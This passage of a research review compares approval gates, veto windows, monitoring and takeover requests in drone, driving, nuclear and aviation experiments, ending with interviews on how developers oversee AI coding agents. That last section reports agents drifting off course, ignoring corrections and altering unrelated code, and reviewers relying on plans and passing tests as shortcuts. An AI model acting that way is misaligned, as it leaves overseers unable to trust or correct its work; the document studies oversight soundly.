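Later researchers usually start from an experiment by Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002). Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft while looking for targets, using manual control, consent and exception. A decision aid gave correct advice every time to one group and 95 percent of the time to the other, and participants were not told which version they had. Ruff and colleagues measured mission efficiency and how many of the aid's mistakes participants caught, and collected ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust.

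According to Porat and colleagues' summary, consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and exception. The workload ratings did not follow a simple ranking, because the effect of the automation level depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the aid. The experiment is therefore better evidence that consent can improve performance than that it reduces workload. It had only twelve participants, divided between two versions of the aid, so it offers limited support for a general rule.

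Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, object that Ruff and colleagues applied a single level of automation to the whole job. Controlling an unmanned aircraft involves keeping it in the air, steering it along a route, and managing its mission and weapons. If the level of automation changes for all three at once, nobody can tell which change helped the operator.

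Ruff and other colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, but two later accounts of its result differ. Cummings and Mitchell write that consent and exception did not differ, while Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, writes that exception led to higher workload and poorer performance. The two accounts may refer to different measures, but the original paper is worth checking before citing the follow-up in favour of gates.

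### A 30-second veto over four aircraft

Management by exception did better in Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, which *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes in full. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operator had to get them to their targets on time, change the plan when something unexpected happened, and answer commanders' questions in a chat window.

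Each person used only one of four versions of the display, but did both an easier session with seven unexpected changes and a harder one with 13.

| Version | Level | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and suggested ways to relieve them |
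| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline, then armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds |

The super-active version, management by exception, performed best on several measures. In the harder session, its operators scored significantly higher than those using the active version, but not significantly higher than those using the manual or passive versions. Scores did not differ in the easier session. Aircraft also spent the least time waiting for attention under management by exception.

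Some of this advantage came from the software itself. With the other three versions, operators had to arm and fire by hand within a 30-second window at every target, while the super-active version did both on time automatically. The better overall score therefore does not show that operators supervised the system better.

People did not report that the exception version was easier, either. They filled in the NASA-TLX, without its physical demand scale, after each session, and their ratings did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.779). Ratings were clearly higher for the harder session, so the questionnaire could detect at least some differences in load.

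Mitchell and colleagues also timed the answers to the chat questions, as a measure of spare mental capacity. They conclude that operators with a veto had as little spare capacity as manual operators, and suggest that people had to work harder to keep track of actions they were not carrying out themselves. This conclusion is stronger than their statistics support. Manual operators were significantly slower to answer than passive and active ones, but they report no significant difference between operators with a veto and either of those groups. In the easier session, operators with a veto seemed to answer faster than manual ones.

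### Did the veto cause automation bias?

Commanders sometimes withdrew a target, and the operator then had to keep the aircraft from attacking it. Operators destroyed eight withdrawn targets, one in the easier session and seven in the harder one. People with the super-active version made more of these mistakes than people with the passive or active versions. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the cause was automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. They also warn that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even where it improves overall performance.

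The experiment gives this warning little support, though the warning is reasonable. The number of mistakes did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.878). Operators with the manual version also made more mistakes than the passive and active groups, even though they had no automatic firing to over-trust. Automation bias could explain the mistakes under exception, but the mistakes under manual control must have another cause, which might have affected both groups.

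There were also very few vetoes to study. Across all the super-active sessions, operators correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times, but they used the veto button for only five of these. In the other eight cases, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that operators understood the situation and were not just clicking in response to messages.

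The scores for situation awareness are harder to accept. Exception operators scored highest for understanding the current situation, but the publications disagree about how this was measured. Cummings and Mitchell say the scores came from the chat questions. According to the 2005 report, the researchers dropped those questions and used observers' ratings instead. Both publications give the same p-value, 0.084, so they probably describe the same ratings. The observers rated this understanding partly by how long aircraft loitered at targets because the operator had not noticed them. When the computer fires automatically, aircraft are less likely to loiter, so the rating could improve even if the operator knew no more.

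All these comparisons are based on three people per version. In the harder session, one operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. With groups this small, a few such differences in strategy could look like an effect of the display.

The experiment also had no true consent condition, because Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, which they considered similar to levels 4 and 6. The active version gave advice about the schedule but never proposed a shot for people to approve, and they still armed and fired by hand. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless treat this version as the closest match to Ruff's consent condition and conclude that consent did worst.

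The active version's problems were specific to the advice it gave. Operators saw warnings of busy periods far ahead and repeatedly asked commanders to postpone targets, often so late that approval was very unlikely. While trying to improve the whole schedule, they neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. This is good evidence that a display that looks helpful can add work, but it doesn't contradict Ruff's result on consent.

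### A veto that people hardly used

Reynolds provides a much closer comparison of a gate with a veto window. He recruited 24 students, eight each from flight training, air traffic control and human factors, to see whether their background affected how well they managed a simulated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft followed a fixed route and took 15 pictures. Software marked vehicles as threats and was right 80 percent of the time. The student had to correct its mistakes.

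Every student worked under both arrangements, with the same kind of pictures and the same software. Under consent, each picture waited until the student accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the computer processed the picture after 15 seconds unless the student processed it first or pressed a button for more time. The students also had to deal with intruding aircraft and respond to a status light.

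| Measure | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time to process a picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Time to respond to the status light | 8.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time to deal with an intruding aircraft | 7.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| NASA-TLX workload, 0 to 100 | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Self-rated situation awareness, 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Reynolds reports a statistical power of 0.055 for workload, but this figure follows from the tiny difference observed. It doesn't show whether the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

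A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The 95 percent interval for workload, calculated from the thesis's figures, runs from about 6 points lower under exception to about 8 points higher. The study therefore makes a very large effect on workload unlikely in this task, but it can't rule out a moderate one. An 8-point difference is about the size of the gap Said and colleagues found between senior physicians and physicians in training.

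The result for accuracy is more precise, with an interval from about 2 percentage points worse under exception to 2 points better. But most of the pictures were easy and scores averaged over 95 percent, so neither arrangement had much room to improve on the other.

A more basic reason for caution is that the veto timer almost never ran out. No student let the computer process more than one picture. Students had 15 seconds to answer and took under four on average, so they behaved in the veto condition just as they did at the approval gate. Reynolds notes that a student who ignored the automatic option in effect flew the same mission twice. Most participants considered the option more of a nuisance than a help.

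The null results therefore suggest only that people may treat a veto window as a gate, answering every request, when requests are few, easy and far from their deadline. Reynolds reports that Ruff and colleagues saw the same habit in their follow-up. The results do not show how workload or accuracy would compare once people started to let requests through, which is when the choice between the two arrangements matters.

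Motivation may have been part of the reason. Reynolds offered a 100-dollar prize for the best performance, and participants often gave it as a reason for staying attentive. An earlier study by Ryan Wasson (2005) used the same missions with a 20-dollar prize. According to Reynolds, Wasson's participants judged 89 percent of pictures correctly under consent and 88 percent under exception, but took 4.6 seconds per picture under consent and 6.0 under exception. They would have taken this much longer if they let about one picture in seven run to the 15-second limit and otherwise answered at the same speed. They may therefore have used the veto window as its designers intended, with little loss of accuracy, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

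Background made no significant difference either. The student pilots gave the lowest workload ratings, averaging 27, compared with 46 for the air traffic control students and 42 for the human factors students, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Reynolds suggests that the pilots may have been comparing the simulation with flying a real aircraft, in which case the scores would reflect how people use the scale as much as the task itself. The students were still in training, so the study can't show how experienced pilots or controllers would have done.

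### Higher levels of automation and failures

Other researchers have compared wider ranges of automation and then made the automation fail. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) did this with a car-navigation task in which people could use an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The arrangements ranged from manual control to full automation. In between, the system advised the person, acted with the person's consent (a decision gate), or acted unless the person vetoed it (a veto window).

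When the expert system failed, people with less situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. The loss of awareness depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was a shift from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. People could still perceive the information but understood it less well.

This gives some support to keeping a person involved through approvals. It doesn't show that the pause for approval itself protects them, because full automation removed the pause, the decision and any influence over the outcome all at once. Choosing a route is also simpler than taking over a plant or an aircraft whose state is changing. The main results are about awareness and decision time, so they are weaker evidence on whether consent or veto was harder work.

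Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied the level of automation separately from the proportion of time it was on. Participants controlled moving targets on a simulated display and also watched a gauge. The automation did some or all of the main task for part of each session, then returned control to the participants.

The level of automation mainly affected performance and situation awareness on the main task. People performed best with low-level automation, which carried out what they had decided. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. How hard people found the main task depended more on the share of time under automation than on its level. They also monitored the gauge better when automation ran for more of the session, presumably because they had more attention to spare.

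A designer who compares a gate with monitoring therefore has to consider both how long each arrangement keeps the operator out of the task and how much authority it gives them. The experiment doesn't settle the comparison because its automation switched on and off on a schedule. An operator who expects to get the task back in a few minutes has a reason to keep track of it that someone on a long, uneventful shift may lack.

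Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) analyzed 18 experiments, ranking each condition by its degree of automation, which is higher when the machine takes on later stages of the work or does more within a stage. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, though less consistently. But people had poorer situation awareness and handled automation failures worse.

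Researchers sometimes call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. It is consistent with the other evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is a reason not to choose an arrangement based on workload ratings from normal operation.

The harm was most likely to appear when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This boundary doesn't separate gates from monitoring, because at a typical decision gate the machine has already selected the action that the person approves, just as it has when the person can veto the action or only watches. A designer who wants to stay on the safer side would have to let the machine present and interpret the evidence but leave the choice of action to the person, rather than add an approval button to an automated decision.

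### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes routine work easier but worsens operators' handling of trouble. They did not find this expected trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room, and they doubt that results from simplified laboratory tasks carry over to complex work.

Members of a control-room crew have more experience than students in a laboratory, and they also have written procedures, colleagues who notice different things, and many other sources of information about the plant. If software takes over one sequence of actions, the crew still has to understand the process to do the rest of its work. Automation that would leave a student with nothing to do may therefore change a crew's job only slightly.

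Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had found no effect of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Such a test must meet two conditions. More automation must make a real difference to routine work, because otherwise there is no benefit to weigh against a loss in performance when the automation fails. The automation must also fail in a way that leaves the operators to recover from it. A plant fault that the automation handles as designed does not meet this second condition, even if it makes the scenario difficult.

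The disagreement is partly about which claim is being tested. Jamieson and Skraaning's result counts against the claim that automating more of a realistic job will usually lower routine workload and weaken the response to trouble. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people who have come to depend on automation will do worse when it fails, because the automation may not have changed the job enough for operators to depend on it.

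For a designer, how closely the experiments resemble the job matters more than how many favour one side. Someone who supervises one automated process alone, with no other reason to follow it, is more like the laboratory participants. A trained crew that shares a plant and works with it all day is more like the nuclear operators, so the meta-analysis is a less reliable guide to how that crew will respond.

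### What else changes along with the gate

An experiment that replaces a gate with a veto or with monitoring usually changes several other things too, and any of them could produce the result.

The level of automation often changes along with the display and the operator's duties. In the four-aircraft study, the computer fired the weapons in only one version, and some versions showed the schedule as a table and others as a timeline. The automation of neighbouring tasks can also matter. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Gloria Calhoun and others in which people did better on two closely linked tasks when both had the same level of automation. Adding a gate to one step may therefore worsen performance just because the step before it has a different level of automation.

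Approval and veto also differ in how many answers the operator must give. With 15 pictures and software that is right 80 percent of the time, an operator gives 15 answers under approval and makes about three corrections under veto. A lower workload under veto could come from answering less often, and a designer might get the same benefit by requiring approval for fewer actions. The gap grows with the number of machines. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, expected the best arrangement to depend on how many vehicles each operator had, and varied both the arrangement and the number of vehicles in the same study.

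A veto creates time pressure because people must object before the system acts. Reynolds gave people a 15-second limit under exception (veto) and no such limit under consent (approval). An experimenter could separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of letting an action proceed when nobody responds by adding the same limit to the consent condition and rejecting the action when time runs out.

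Whether approval or veto works better can depend on how reliable the automation is. Suppose an operator ignores 100 requests. At an approval gate, none of the actions happens. Under a veto, software that is right 95 percent of the time carries out 95 good actions and five bad ones, and software that is right 80 percent of the time carries out 80 good and 20 bad. The better choice also depends on how much harm a bad action does compared with a delay. Ruff and colleagues varied the aid's accuracy, but most comparisons test only one level.

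None of the experiments in the table below isolates the effect of a defined intervention point by adding a marked pause for a decision and changing nothing else. Reynolds came closest to changing one thing at a time, but he kept the request in both conditions and varied what happened when the operator did not respond. Endsley and Kiris covered the widest range of control, but their fully automated condition also removed the operator's say. The direct evidence therefore covers degrees of automation and consent versus veto, so a designer choosing between a decision gate and continuous monitoring has to rely mainly on separate studies of each.

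| Study | People and task | Conditions | Workload | Other results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues (2002) | 12 people; one, two or four simulated aircraft | Manual, consent, exception | Ratings; effect of level depended on number of aircraft and accuracy of the aid | Consent performed best | Small groups; one level for the whole job |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12 people, mostly military; four simulated aircraft | Two manual displays, advice, exception | NASA-TLX: no significant difference; chat response times differed | Exception best on several measures; wrong-target errors did not differ significantly | Three people per version; no consent condition |
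| Reynolds | 24 students; pictures from a simulated aircraft | Consent, exception | NASA-TLX: 37.8 and 38.6 | No significant differences | Veto timer almost never ran out |
| Endsley and Kiris (1995) | Car-navigation decisions with an expert system | Manual, advice, consent, veto, full automation | Not the central result | Lower awareness went with slower decisions after a failure | Control and involvement changed together |
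| Kaber and Endsley (2004) | Simulated target control plus a gauge to watch | Several levels, switched on for different shares of the time | Depended mainly on time under automation | Low-level automation performed best | Automation handed the task back on a schedule |
| Onnasch and colleagues (2014) | Meta-analysis of 18 experiments | Lower to higher degrees of automation | Tended to fall in routine work | Better routine performance, worse handling of failures | Does not separate gates from monitoring |
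| Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) | Professional operators; realistic nuclear control room | Different degrees of automation | Expected trade-off did not appear | No evidence that more automation worsened handling of trouble | Critics dispute that it tested automation failure properly |

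## Replacing constant watching with a request to take over

A takeover request falls between continuous monitoring and a decision gate. Until the request comes, the person can read, work or rest instead of spending hours watching for a rare event. The process would wait for an answer at a decision gate, but after a takeover request it keeps running while the person works out what is happening. Because the machine now does the monitoring, safety depends on it detecting early enough that it is about to need help.

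### What driving levels 2 and 3 ask of the driver

Cars are the clearest case because the standard scale for driving automation distinguishes drivers who must watch the road from drivers who do not have to. The scale comes from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5, and is unrelated to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at once. At level 3, the car also monitors the road, and the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation* (Cabrall, 2019) describes the level 2 driver as a full-time supervisor and the level 3 driver as an on-call backup.

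| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, all the time | The car |
| Who marks the moment to act | The driver, though the car may also give warnings | The car, with a takeover request |
| What the driver may do meanwhile | Supervise the car | Other activities, such as reading |
| Time to take over | None guaranteed | The lead time between the request and the car's limit |
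| If the driver does nothing | The car may carry on into the hazard | The car reaches a situation that it cannot handle |

Level 2 and level 3 automation can feel the same to the driver, since the car steers itself in both. A driver who reads a book in a level 2 car has stopped watching the road, as level 3 allows, but without the warning to take over that a level 3 car is supposed to give.

### Workload while the automation copes

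Drivers rate automated driving as easier than manual driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) drew on 32 studies in simulators and on roads. On a scale from 0 to 100, workload averaged 43.5 for manual driving and 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. It averaged 22.7 for highly automated driving, in which the car also steers.

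Automating the speed lowered the ratings by about 5 points, and automating the steering as well lowered them by another 16. A driver who steers has to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds, so cruise control alone leaves little freedom to look away. The same pattern appeared in 12 studies that gave drivers tasks on a screen in the car. Drivers completed 12 percent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161 percent more in highly automated driving.

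These averages don't show how much of the relief comes from permission to stop watching. De Winter and colleagues counted a car as highly automated if it controlled both speed and steering, whether or not the driver had to supervise it. Their figure of 22.7 therefore combines roughly level 2 and level 3 automation. Greenlee's simulator study showed that drivers who actually search the road for hazards at level 2 can find the work demanding.

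Automation could raise or lower drivers' situation awareness. Drivers who had a reason or an instruction to look for objects around them could notice more with automation than without it, because they had attention to spare. Drivers who took up other activities knew less about the road than manual drivers did. At level 3, this lower awareness is part of the design, which is meant to let drivers do something else.

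### How long people take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time here means the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The experiments supplied 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

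The table gives the average difference between two conditions in the same experiment. This comparison is the best evidence of cause because everything else stayed the same.

| Difference between conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long lead time instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert* | +1.19 seconds |
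| Other traffic present* | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at another task with both hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| A request, instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 seconds |

\* Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers holding a phone need about a second longer to take over than drivers doing a task on a fixed screen. A carmaker that wants to let drivers watch films therefore has good reason to show them on the dashboard. The request to take over should also include a sound or vibration, because a driver watching a film may not see a light.

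People take over more slowly when they have a longer lead time, probably because they use the time they have. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. In another, people told to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they are motivated to. The 2.72-second average blends the two across many experiments, so it is a poor estimate of the time a driver needs.

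The average takeover time is a poor basis for setting a lead time, because half or nearly half of drivers will be slower. In the meta-analysis, groups with longer average times also varied much more (a correlation of 0.82). Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 9 percent of drivers would then take more than 5 seconds, and about 2 percent would take more than 7. Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about their data in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, noting that collisions come from these outliers.

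They also warn that the meta-analysis covers how soon people took over but not how well they did it. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane is still recorded as fast. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. People took over a full second faster the second time, which suggests that many of the published times come from people who were already expecting a request. A driver who gets the first request after three uneventful weeks is likely to be slower.

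### Why a quiet drive can end in a rush

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour while the driver reads a magazine. Roadworks have closed the lane ahead, and the car asks the driver to take over seven seconds before it reaches them, or about 230 metres away. The driver has to notice the signal, put down the magazine, look up, find the cones, check whether the next lane is free, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then act. Someone driving by hand would have seen the warning signs and would already know that there was a lorry alongside. If moving hands and eyes back to the road takes three seconds, the level 3 driver has four left for everything else.

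A driver asked to take over must rebuild an understanding of the situation, just as an operator does at a decision gate. The operator may be able to take 20 seconds to decide about a valve, but a driver in a moving car can't wait that long. Being free to ignore the road lowers the driver's workload before the request but adds to it afterward, because the driver has more to catch up on.

A peak this short barely changes an average rating. If workload is 20 for 59 minutes and 80 for one minute, the average for the hour is only 21. De Winter and colleagues' low figure for highly automated driving is therefore compatible with a very hard minute in some of the drives. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis offers only indirect evidence of such a peak, because they compared take-over times, not workload.

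### Knowing the limit, and leaving time

How early a car can request a takeover depends on when it can detect the limit it is approaching. If a system works only on motorways, the car can use its map to alert the driver ten minutes before the exit, which leaves time to finish a task such as reading a chapter. Sensors may detect missing lane markings or an object in the road only seconds before the car reaches them. The hardest case is a failure that the system doesn't detect, because it then makes no request.

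A driver who is supposed to be watching may catch a silent failure, but not reliably. De Winter and Stanton found that people responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did nothing when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly. A level 3 driver who is reading a magazine is even less likely to notice a silent failure. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore removes a weak backup, which is acceptable only if silent failures are very rare.

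The lead time a driver needs depends on what they were doing. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 experiments and found that lead times averaged 6.4 seconds, with three, four, six and seven seconds the most common. Two other reviews, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, suggest that this is often too short. Jonas Radlmayr and Klaus Bengler (2015) judged anything under seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and found that people took over better with more time. Marcel Walch and colleagues (2017) concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, but stressed that the driver's state and the traffic both matter.

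To give the driver ten seconds' warning at 120 kilometres an hour, the car has to recognise from 333 metres away that it won't cope, which is much harder than braking for an obstacle it can already see. If the sensors can't reach that far, the designer can lower the speed, restrict what the driver may do, or accept that the driver's role is really level 2.

### Telling the driver what is wrong

A chime alone doesn't explain why the driver needs to act. In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski used a simulated level 2 car to test alerts that explained the situation. A display above the dashboard described each upcoming event and how the car would behave. If the driver was not paying attention or had to take over, the system added a chime, a spoken description and a seat vibration. The comparison system only tracked the driver's eyes. It flashed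 a light after seven seconds of inattention, then added a vibration and then a tone if the driver kept looking away. Seven people drove for 15 minutes with each system while doing simple tasks on a tablet.

Drivers rated their awareness of events before they happened at 6.54 out of 7 with the explanations and 4.76 without. NASA-TLX workload was 44.3 with explanations and 42.1 without, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. Drivers with explanations looked away from the road more while the automation was on, but in the seconds before a takeover they watched it 77 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for drivers without explanations. A takeover request should have roughly this effect, letting drivers attend less when nothing is happening and bringing their attention back in time.

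The evidence is still weak. Pradhan and colleagues pooled the ratings of all the events and tested 67 pairs of answers from seven people as if the pairs were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The drivers also rated their own awareness after both drives, and people who have just heard a description of an event will naturally say they knew about it.

### When most requests are false

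A system can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because hazards are rare. Suppose a car checks the road at regular intervals, and one interval in 1,000 contains a hazard that needs the driver. The car detects 99 percent of these hazards, but it also asks the driver to take over in 1 percent of the intervals without a hazard.

Over 100,000 intervals, there are 100 hazards, and the car issues requests for 99 of them. In the other 99,900 intervals, it issues 999 false requests. The driver receives 1,098 requests in all, and 99 ÷ 1,098, or about 9 percent, are real. In general:

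share of real requests = (hazard rate × detection rate) ÷ (hazard rate × detection rate + (1 − hazard rate) × false-alarm rate)

| Hazard rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

The chance that an alarm is real depends mainly on how the false-alarm rate compares with how often hazards occur, and better detection barely changes it. Installing the same software where hazards are rarer therefore makes its alarms less believable.

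If each interval lasts ten seconds, a real hazard occurs about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes, and a false request about every 17 minutes. A driver who answers every request properly gets little of the rest that level 3 is meant to allow. The driver could instead look up first and decide whether the request is real, but with a lead time of seven seconds and a takeover that needs three, spending two seconds deciding leaves only two to spare. Some drivers will eventually stop responding, because nine or ten times out of eleven ignoring the request does no harm. Cabrall describes this as the "cry-wolf effect", in which unnecessary alerts make people less likely to trust a driver-monitoring system and less willing to follow it. Habituation to a repeated signal adds to the problem.

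Making the system less sensitive cuts false requests by nine-tenths in the fourth row of the table, but the car then misses ten hazards in every 100 instead of one. At a console where someone is watching anyway, that person can still catch a hazard the alarm misses. Here the driver is reading, so the designer has to reduce false requests by telling hazards from harmless scenes more accurately, rather than just raising the threshold. Making each request quick to check also helps, because a driver who can see at a glance that the road is clear spends less time wondering whether the request was false.

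### A ground vehicle that requests help

Takeover requests are also used outside cars, and a recent experiment tested how they affect an operator's sense of responsibility. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) had 33 people follow simulated transport missions on video. An unmanned ground vehicle drove along a route while a drone flew about ten seconds ahead and sent back pictures. The vehicle stopped at a parked truck or a stack of logs. In one mission, it drove on by itself and the participant could not intervene. In the other, it issued a takeover request, and the participant chose between letting it continue and taking manual control. Everyone did both missions, which lasted about ten minutes each.

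| Rating | Without operator input | With takeover requests | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome, 1 to 7 | 2.94 | 3.85 | p < 0.001 |
| Mental demand, 20-point scale | 6.46 | 6.27 | p = 0.952 |
| Reliability of the system, 1 to 7 | 5.15 | 4.66 | p = 0.002 |

People felt more responsible when they had decisions to make, but did not report a higher mental workload. Andersson and Othman recommend the version with requests to take over partly for this reason.

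The workload result supports only limited conclusions, as the researchers largely acknowledge. Each video ended as soon as the participant made a choice, so nobody drove the vehicle, and the experiment left out the part of a takeover when workload should peak. The missions were short, participants had no other tasks, and mental demand was the only NASA-TLX scale used. Participants also watched every video in both missions and answered questions after each one, so the requests to take over didn't free them from watching.

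By the five questions, the arrangement was closer to a decision gate, because the vehicle had already stopped when it issued the request. In the other mission, people could only watch, which was not continuous monitoring either, because a monitor can intervene. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that people feel more responsible when they are asked for a decision than when they can only watch.

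Participants rated the vehicle as less reliable when it requested help, even though it met the same scenes in both missions. Andersson and Othman suggest that a request may look like a weakness, and that participants were left wondering because they never saw how the situation ended. Another possible reason is that the path was actually clear in every request analysed, so to participants these requests were much like false alarms.

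The drone's earlier picture, shown with the request, strongly affected whether participants took control. They did so in 7.6 percent of cases when the picture also showed a clear path, and in 31.8 percent when it showed an obstacle that was no longer there. Several were confused about when the picture had been taken. A request should therefore give the age of any evidence it includes, as the thesis recommends.

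### Army aviators and automation that switches itself on

In a US Army experiment reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in both directions between aviators and software. Twenty-four aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer: responding to lights, setting radios, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing fuel. The software estimated their workload from a model of the tasks in progress. It could take over a task when the estimate was too high and hand one back when it was too low. Handoffs were either voluntary, where a switch changed colour and the aviator decided whether to make the change, or forced, where the software made the change itself.

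Only part of this resembles a takeover request, and the closest match is a forced return, in which the aviator had to start another task with no lead time. But the aviators were already at the controls and busy, so they had far less to catch up on than a driver who had been reading a magazine.

The type of handoff made no significant difference to workload, either on a combination of ten measures (p = 0.205) or in the NASA-TLX ratings, which averaged between 60 and 62 in all conditions. The aviators also rated their workload every 30 seconds, which could reveal a peak after a handoff, but the report includes only averages for whole ten-minute sessions.

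Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension, which researchers tested by freezing the screen and asking questions. Scores averaged 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. Part of the gain may come from aviators remembering their own actions, because one sample question was about which tasks had been automated, which was easier to answer for people who had made the switch themselves. On questions about what was on the screen at that moment, aviators scored lower with voluntary handoffs, 0.56 against 0.64. The measure of trust also improved, mainly because aviators spent less time checking the fuel task while it was automated, but their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ between the two kinds of handoff.

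Vogl and colleagues also added a panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits at which the software would act. They conclude that the panel raised workload, and they advise leaving such displays off during demanding phases of flight. The averages in their report cast doubt on this. Multitasking efficiency was higher with the panel (about 0.80, against 0.63 without it), and so were scores for responding to the lights, although they describe both as worse. The NASA-TLX ratings did not change. The panel also showed why the software moved tasks around, rather than explaining a fault in the outside world, so the experiment does not justify leaving an explanation out of a takeover request.

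## What happens when people approve or watch AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent may approve its actions, watch it run and check its finished work, all within an hour. Most research on this concerns software developers, and it covers what they approve and miss far better than how hard they find the work.

### Four places to supervise an agent

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describes four kinds of oversight, which the table matches to the task types in the five questions.

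| Kind of oversight | What the developer does | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Writes standing instructions, lists forbidden actions, decides how much the agent may do alone | None while the agent runs |
| Planning together | Revises a plan with the agent and splits the job into small pieces | Decision gate, if the agent waits for approval of the plan |
| Watching it run | Reads the log of actions or the agent's stated reasoning, and stops it if necessary | Continuous monitoring |
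| Reviewing the result | Reads the changed code, runs tests, asks for corrections | Decision gate, if the code stays out of the product until the developer accepts it |

Permission prompts, in which the agent asks for approval of a single action, are another decision gate during the run. The limits the developer sets beforehand determine how many prompts appear.

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when corrected, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

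Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed other code while fixing the fault. If a change is 400 lines long and needs three corrections, a careful reviewer reads about 1,600 lines.

The developers used four shortcuts to reduce this work:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
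- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because nobody could read all the material. But the shortcuts carry different risks. Relying on tests is reasonable if somebody has checked that the tests cover what matters. Developers who trust the agent on an unfamiliar subject skip checking its work where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

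Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewer asked the developers what they did before, during and after a run, which partly explains the neat division into kinds. The finding that people rarely watch agents may not apply to agents that run for hours.

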